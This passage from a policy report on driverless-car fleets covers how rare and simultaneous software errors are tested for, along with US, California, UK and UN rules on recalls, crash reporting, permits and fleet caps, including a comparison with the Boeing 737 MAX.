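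Silent running measures frequency well because it counts real encounters. It reveals repetition where the versions differ, and concentration if someone labels the people involved. It could also reveal some kinds of simultaneity. For example, if every car logs when the new version would have requested remote assistance, the company can add up the requests minute by minute and compare them with the staff on duty. This would show the effect of a blackout only if the new version was running silently during one.

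### A few vehicles first

After these tests, a company can release the software to part of its fleet, then to more cars if nothing goes wrong. Suppose it starts with 40 of 4,000 robotaxis for two weeks. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, the 40 cars drive about 77,000 miles in that time. An error that occurs once in 10,000 miles will show up about eight times, but one that occurs once in a million miles has only a 7 percent chance of appearing. With 400 cars the chance is 54 percent, and with the whole fleet the error occurs about eight times in two weeks.

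A staged release therefore limits the harm from frequent errors, but most rare ones still reach the whole fleet. Waymo's faulty school-bus release spread gradually while schools in Austin were open, but the company traced no incident to it until after it was in wide use. The correction also went out in stages, which left the old error in some cars for up to 12 days longer than in others.

Trying each release on a few cars first can reveal repetition if the error is common enough. It is a poor test for concentration of risk in a small group, because a few cars meet few people from any such group. It can also create concentration, because the people who live where the trial cars drive are the first exposed to the risks of every release.

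Testing forty cars spread over several cities also can't show what happens when many cars need help at once. Forty cars will never overload 70 remote assistants, and one stalled car rarely blocks a street that three would block. A car tested alone at a traffic light without power may pass every time. In San Francisco, most cars got through such lights until hundreds needed answers from remote assistants at once. To find delays caused by a shared queue, the company has to test the whole system with a realistic number of cars, staff and phone lines. It could simulate an evening when traffic lights fail across a city, or run a drill in which many parked cars send requests at the same time.

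### Letting the fleet grow with the evidence

The formula for deaths not excluded also suggests how fast a fleet could grow. If a fleet has driven n miles without a certain kind of failure, its record can't rule out about three such failures in the next n miles. If it drives 10n more miles before a review, that number rises to about 30. A company that wants to keep the number at three must stop for a review each time its total mileage doubles. A fleet starting from 275 million clean miles would need about six doublings to exceed the 12 billion miles that the million-car fleet drives in a year.

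Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend pilot studies before widespread use, and rules designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) describes a proposal to allow limited fleets after a preliminary safety assessment and use them to collect more data.

Expanding a fleet in steps works best for testing how often a rare situation occurs and how often an error repeats, because each step adds miles. For problems that affect many cars at once, the number of cars in one place matters more than total mileage. A million miles without a failure by 200 cars in a city are weak evidence about how 800 cars would do there, so a review should look at the largest number of cars that have handled a day of difficult conditions together.

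### Assessment that continues after release

In many safety-critical industries, companies review the evidence from operation every year or less often. Popov considers this too slow for driverless cars, and proposes that the cars update their own risk estimates as they drive. His method separates two things that an average combines:

a car's risk per mile = sum over all conditions of (its share of miles in that condition × the risk per mile there)

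The fleet's pooled data give the crash rate in each driving condition, and a car's overall rate depends on how much it drives in each. Suppose the rate is 0.5 crashes per million miles on easy roads and 5 on hard ones. A fleet that does 5 percent of its driving on hard roads averages about 0.7 crashes per million miles. A car that does 45 percent of its driving there has a rate of about 2.5, more than three times the fleet average, even though it runs the same software.

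Popov demonstrates the method with five imaginary cars that each drive 100 miles. One car drives 45 of its miles in the most dangerous condition. Its predicted risk rises, although no car has had an accident, because it drives in worse conditions than the original estimate assumed. In a second version, the same car has two accidents, each in a different condition. The maker's estimates for both conditions are still better than the original ones, because the other cars' safe miles outweigh the accidents.

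The method can show how often failures occur and whether they recur within a condition. It can also show whether they are concentrated in certain places, such as school streets, if the conditions include those places. But it counts miles one at a time, so simultaneous failures would look like an unlucky run. Popov's main version also treats the risks in different conditions as independent, though he concedes that one fault may cause failures in several of them. Allowing for this makes a high overall risk more likely, much as correlation between cars makes a very bad day more likely.

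He invented his examples because the accident databases he examined in the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail. A company has that detail for its own fleet, but its cars must also recognize the conditions they are driving in. A car that doesn't recognize a construction zone will record the miles there as ordinary freeway miles, and the zone will appear safer than it is.

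Popov suggests that if the data are good enough, a maker could also use them to warn or stop only the cars whose mix of conditions makes them too dangerous, and leave the rest of the fleet on the road.

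## Law and oversight: recalls, permits and limits on fleet size

Traffic law punishes drivers for what they did, and recall law removes faulty parts from cars. Neither fits very well when a whole fleet uses the same driving algorithm, because a company determines how the cars drive, and the fault is a behavior that every car has but most never show. American regulators have mostly applied existing rules to these fleets, though California rewrote its permit rules in 2026. Britain has passed a law that makes the company responsible for how the cars drive.

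### A defect in every car

NHTSA treats driving software as "motor vehicle equipment" (*Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2025). The law that covers brakes and airbags therefore also covers software, and a company must recall vehicles if a software defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

Courts worked out what counts as a defect in cases about hardware. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), which concerned truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. Significant meant more than trivial, and fewer failures are needed when the failure is more dangerous. With software, one failure can be enough, because once engineers know why one car hit a bus, they know that every other car running the same software can do the same.

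A recall report includes an estimate of the share of vehicles that have the defect. If a supplier delivers a bad batch of bolts, that share might be 2 percent, which indicates how many cars will eventually fail. For software defects, the share is nearly always 100 percent because all the cars have the same code, so it no longer indicates how many will fail. Cruise's estimate of one serious collision every 10 million to 100 million miles was far more informative, but companies don't have to provide a rate.

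The company chooses the remedy, and NHTSA does not have to approve an update before the cars receive it. This allows quick repairs, but the people who missed the error are also the first to judge whether they have fixed it. NHTSA can investigate later, as it did with Waymo and the school buses, almost a year after the update. A car may pass a school bus for several reasons, so the evidence is harder to judge than when an engineer can point to one cause in the code. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. A diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position and shut the driving system down. Pony.ai corrected the code in all three affected cars, and NHTSA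 accepted the remedy.

Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department may immediately suspend a company's permit for vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. If the recall covers a whole fleet, the suspension could too. This power makes sense for a defect that nobody has repaired, but it also gives a company a reason to delay declaring a defect until it has repaired its cars. Federal law limits that delay by requiring a company to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, but the company largely controls when it makes that determination.

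### What companies must report

NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or driver assistance was active at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. They have five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to a hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. In 2021 they had one day, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and companies must report most minor collisions monthly.

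*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the 2025 revision significantly eases some of these duties. One gap particularly affects driver assistance. If a car with Tesla's FSD hits a wall and needs towing, but no airbag opens and nobody goes to a hospital, the order doesn't require Tesla to report the crash.

Unlike Waymo's own safety comparison, the order also covers crashes that a company's car allegedly contributed to without touching anyone, for example by making two other drivers swerve into each other. There must still be a physical impact, so the order did not require reports on the seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes on May 18, 2026, and hit nothing, or on any of the 1,593 stops during the San Francisco blackout. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. That count can include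 minor scrapes, but it leaves out incidents such as a blocked ambulance.

NHTSA can still investigate incidents without a crash, but it has to learn about them some other way, as it did with the school bus in Atlanta.

The reports are also hard to use for finding repeated errors. The order does not require mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the crash description and whether the car was inside its operating domain. NHTSA still receives these details, but outside researchers may be unable to tell whether similar crashes involved the same software release. NHTSA also says that in earlier reports, companies sometimes classed driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

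California now collects some of the missing data. Companies with a deployment permit must report their miles every quarter, along with each "immobilization" of a driverless car. For each immobilization, they must provide the details San Francisco lacked after the blackout: how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were immobilized at once.

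The definition is narrow, though. A stop counts only if it happens in an active traffic lane and ends with someone retrieving the car or driving it, in person or remotely. Nearly all the cars that stopped in the blackout drove on by themselves, so the new reports would have covered at most about 60 of the 1,593 stops. A car that blocked a street for 40 minutes while waiting for an answer, then drove on, would not appear in them.

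For privately owned cars, companies can also leave out the date, time and place of each immobilization. This protects owners' privacy but would hide a cluster like the one in Joppa, Maryland, where several Teslas had trouble at the same red light.

### California's permits

Most companies must test for 50,000 miles on public roads before applying for a deployment permit. An error that occurs once in a million miles has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in that test, but a fleet of 4,000 busy robotaxis would make it 200 times a year. The test mileage is a check that the system basically works, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

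A company needs new approval to drive on another type of road, in a new area or at different hours, to add a vehicle model, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It does not need new approval to add cars or change software within the terms of its permit, even if it goes from 100 cars to 10,000 or replaces its method of predicting other road users. Waymo replaced its prediction method in August 2025, and its cars began driving past school buses.

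Requiring approval for every update would delay repairs. Cruise corrected the bus error in 300 cars within two days, whereas a month of review would have left the error on the road for that month. A lighter rule could require notice of large changes and a staged release, with an exception for urgent repairs. California, by contrast, makes updates mandatory for privately owned cars, whose driving systems may not operate on public roads until the cars have the latest safety and map updates. This prevents owners from keeping a version with a known error, but also from keeping an older, safer version if an update introduces a new error.

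Before April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit when something went wrong, and it had acted against just two companies, according to the Assembly's paper. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and stopped in intersections, the department preferred to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. It can now order such a cut itself, even for a single area. It can also restrict road types, weather or hours, or require a person in the car. In November it used this power to bar Waymo from freeways while leaving the city service running, according to CBS News.

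The department must normally give 30 days' notice of a restriction, but a restriction can take effect immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The benefit of a smaller fleet depends on the kind of failure. Halving the number of cars halves the repetitions of an error, so cyclists whom the software can't detect are still endangered, but half as often. The reduction helps much more when cars are waiting in a shared queue for an assistant. In the blackout example with 61 free assistants, 129 of 800 cars were waiting for an answer. With 400 cars, the same staff would have no backlog.

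### Police notices, remote staff and emergencies

Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the behavior as dangerous.

The rules set no penalty for a notice. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company anyway, and that what matters is what happens afterward. That seems right for a shared decision rule, because ten notices for the same maneuver are evidence about every car in the fleet. With the new mileage reports, the DMV can calculate whether such violations are becoming rarer per mile. A threshold of ten tickets, after which a human driver may lose a license, makes no sense for a company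 that drives 200 million miles a year.

After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the DMV depends on the company to pass it on. According to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear how police could check that the company has done so. In 2023 Cruise left the most important fact out of its reports to regulators, so having police send a copy directly to the DMV would be an easy safeguard. The rules require police to do this only when the officer issues the notice without stopping the car.

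The state also requires remote assistants to have training and a driver's license, though the license may be foreign, so they can work abroad. Since July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation. Remote staff must be able to immobilize a car or get it moved when an official tells them to. A few people could have handled the dispatchers' 31 calls during the blackout, provided they didn't also have to handle requests from the cars.

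The deployment rules require companies to answer calls from officials within 30 seconds, but this limit doesn't cover cars waiting for an answer from an assistant. Companies must describe their response times in the safety case, but the rules set no fixed ratio of assistants to cars. A company could therefore answer every call from the fire department on time while hundreds of its cars wait in a queue.

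Officials can also close an area to driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. The company must send its fleet the instruction within two minutes. The cars behind a closed freeway lane seem to have lacked such a quick warning. The instruction works only if the cars have a connection and room to move, so a car stuck in gridlock will receive it but be unable to leave.

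These emergency duties had been in force for three days when Waymo cars got stuck around the Presidio on July 4. Mayor Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary that the state's framework did not adequately cover major incidents, "planned or not". According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he also cited reports that the manual override for emergency crews had not worked as designed. He wants a working override, more openness about large events, and proof that companies can handle large-scale incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons learned.

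Such proof would fill a gap, because 50,000 test miles by a few cars do not show how 800 cars would behave in a blackout. Keeping robotaxis away from big events would be simpler. Smith accepts this as a short-term measure in some situations, but he objects that a janitor or an emergency-room technician still has to get to work that night. In his essay on the blackout, he calls local officials some of the best informed and "least empowered" people in the field. In San Francisco, for example, firefighters dealt with the stalled cars, but the mayor had to ask the state for rules. The state also divides oversight between agencies. The Public Utilities Commission has its own requirements for robotaxi services, which the April rules left unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

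### Caps on the number of vehicles

The United States and the European Union both have numerical limits that appear to restrict exposure to a single algorithm's errors, but lawmakers in neither place designed them for that purpose.

American law allows NHTSA to exempt a manufacturer from federal safety standards for up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. A company may need such an exemption for a car without a steering wheel or pedals. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to raise the limit in steps to 100,000, but the bill did not become law. A House proposal in early 2026 would have set it at 90,000. NHTSA has also widened a separate exemption program, once limited to imported vehicles, to include American-built ones, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*.

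The cap applies only to exempt cars, so it doesn't limit how many cars that meet the ordinary standards can run the same software. Waymo could put 4,000 cars on the road because they have steering wheels and pedals, although no one uses them. The cap therefore restricts unusual hardware and limits exposure only incidentally.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles apply to the driving system itself. They allowed approval only in small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. In March 2025 the European Commission announced plans to allow approval of larger series.

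A yearly limit slows a fleet's growth but doesn't stop it. After five years, 7,500 cars of one type could be in use, and at 50,000 miles each they would drive 375 million miles a year. A company could also install the same software in two types of car and double that mileage. To limit how often one error can repeat, a regulator would have to count the miles driven under each decision rule instead of the number of cars of each type.

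National or continental caps on fleet size do even less against simultaneous failures. In San Francisco's blackout area, 829 Waymo cars were driving, well under either limit. California's power to reduce a fleet in one area suits that problem better, but the DMV has to decide to use it.

### Britain and the United Nations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself only if a company has become its "authorised self-driving entity" and taken responsibility for how it drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not guilty of the offense. The authorities can instead fine the company, require it to correct the problem, or change or withdraw the authorization for every car it covers.

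Automated vehicles must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver and easier to apply to a single maneuver. A careful driver doesn't pass a stopped school bus, so a fleet that does so repeatedly falls short of the standard in that situation, even if its overall injury rate is low.

The act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations before it can take effect. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of commercial services from spring 2026 and implement the full act in the second half of 2027.

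Under UN rules, which Britain, the EU and Japan use but the United States does not, a vehicle needs approval before sale. UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping on highways since 2021, at first up to 60 kilometers per hour and since 2023 up to 130. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving systems in general and passed it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which adopts such rules. Under the draft, companies would have to present a safety case, have their safety management audited, and monitor and report on their vehicles after sale. The monitoring matters most for a fleet, because approval before sale can't reveal errors that take 100 million miles to appear.

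### An estimate for a whole fleet: the Boeing 737 MAX

Car recall reports rarely include an estimate of how many accidents a defect will cause if it stays in the fleet. American aviation regulators do make such estimates, but the best-known one shows that an estimate alone may not prevent another crash.

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. On November 7 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond. In early December its analysts estimated that without a correction, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, even if 99 of 100 crews responded correctly. They assumed a fleet of roughly 4,800 planes and a life of some 45 years. A congressional committee made the estimate public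 a year later.

The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate of 15 crashes in 45 years averaged one every three years and assumed a fleet of 4,800 planes. Far fewer were in service, so the risk over a few months looked small. On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the type three days later.

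Fewer than 400 of the planes were flying by then. If we spread the 15 crashes evenly over 4,800 planes that each fly for 25 to 45 years, the chance of a second crash within those 132 days was under 2 percent. The estimate was probably too low, though the FAA may have been very unlucky. Real crews may have had more trouble than the analysts assumed. Carmakers make a similar assumption when they count on a supervising driver to correct the software.

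Cruise's decision to keep driving on October 3, 2023, before it had any estimate of the risk, is also a warning. When the risk is that uncertain and a fleet can stop within hours, it seems better to stop first and restart once the cause is clear. Stopping robotaxis is easier than grounding airliners, because robotaxi passengers can usually find another way across town.

*We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay from about 2018 in Issues in Science and Technology, also holds aviation up as a model because accident investigators publish what they learn, so every airline benefits from the lessons of one airline's crash. The essay criticizes driverless-car companies for keeping the data from their mistakes to themselves, which it calls a "privatization of learning".

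### The industry's objections

Companies' main objection to tighter rules is that delay leads to more deaths. In a reply to a critical journalist quoted in the same essay, Elon Musk claimed that Autopilot, if available everywhere, would have saved about half a million of the more than one million people killed on the roads each year. There was no good evidence for that figure, but the argument deserves an answer if a system really is safer than the people it replaces.

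Suppose a regulator removes 100 million robotaxi miles a year. By a rough calculation from the rates Waymo claims, robotaxis would have had 67 injury crashes over that distance and human drivers would have 377, so the restriction would add 310. But nearly half of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger on board. If the passengers drive their own cars and cover only 50 million miles, they would have about 190 injury crashes, and the restriction would add roughly 120. That is still a lot of harm for a general cap on miles to cause. A ban on one dangerous kind of driving removes far fewer miles, so it needs to prevent much less harm to be worthwhile.

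Companies also object to having different rules in every state, and their trade association has long asked Congress for a single national framework. One national rule would save them work and could spread good standards, but any mistake in it would apply in every state. The trucking company Kodiak, however, praised California's April rules for bringing clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Kodiak stood to benefit because those rules also opened the state to heavy driverless trucks.

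The objection to disclosure is that competitors could exploit the data. Waymo cited trade secrets after the blackout. A passing algorithm may well be a trade secret, but it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from knowing how many minutes a car stood in front of an ambulance. The argument about delay doesn't apply to such reports either, because they don't take any cars off the road.
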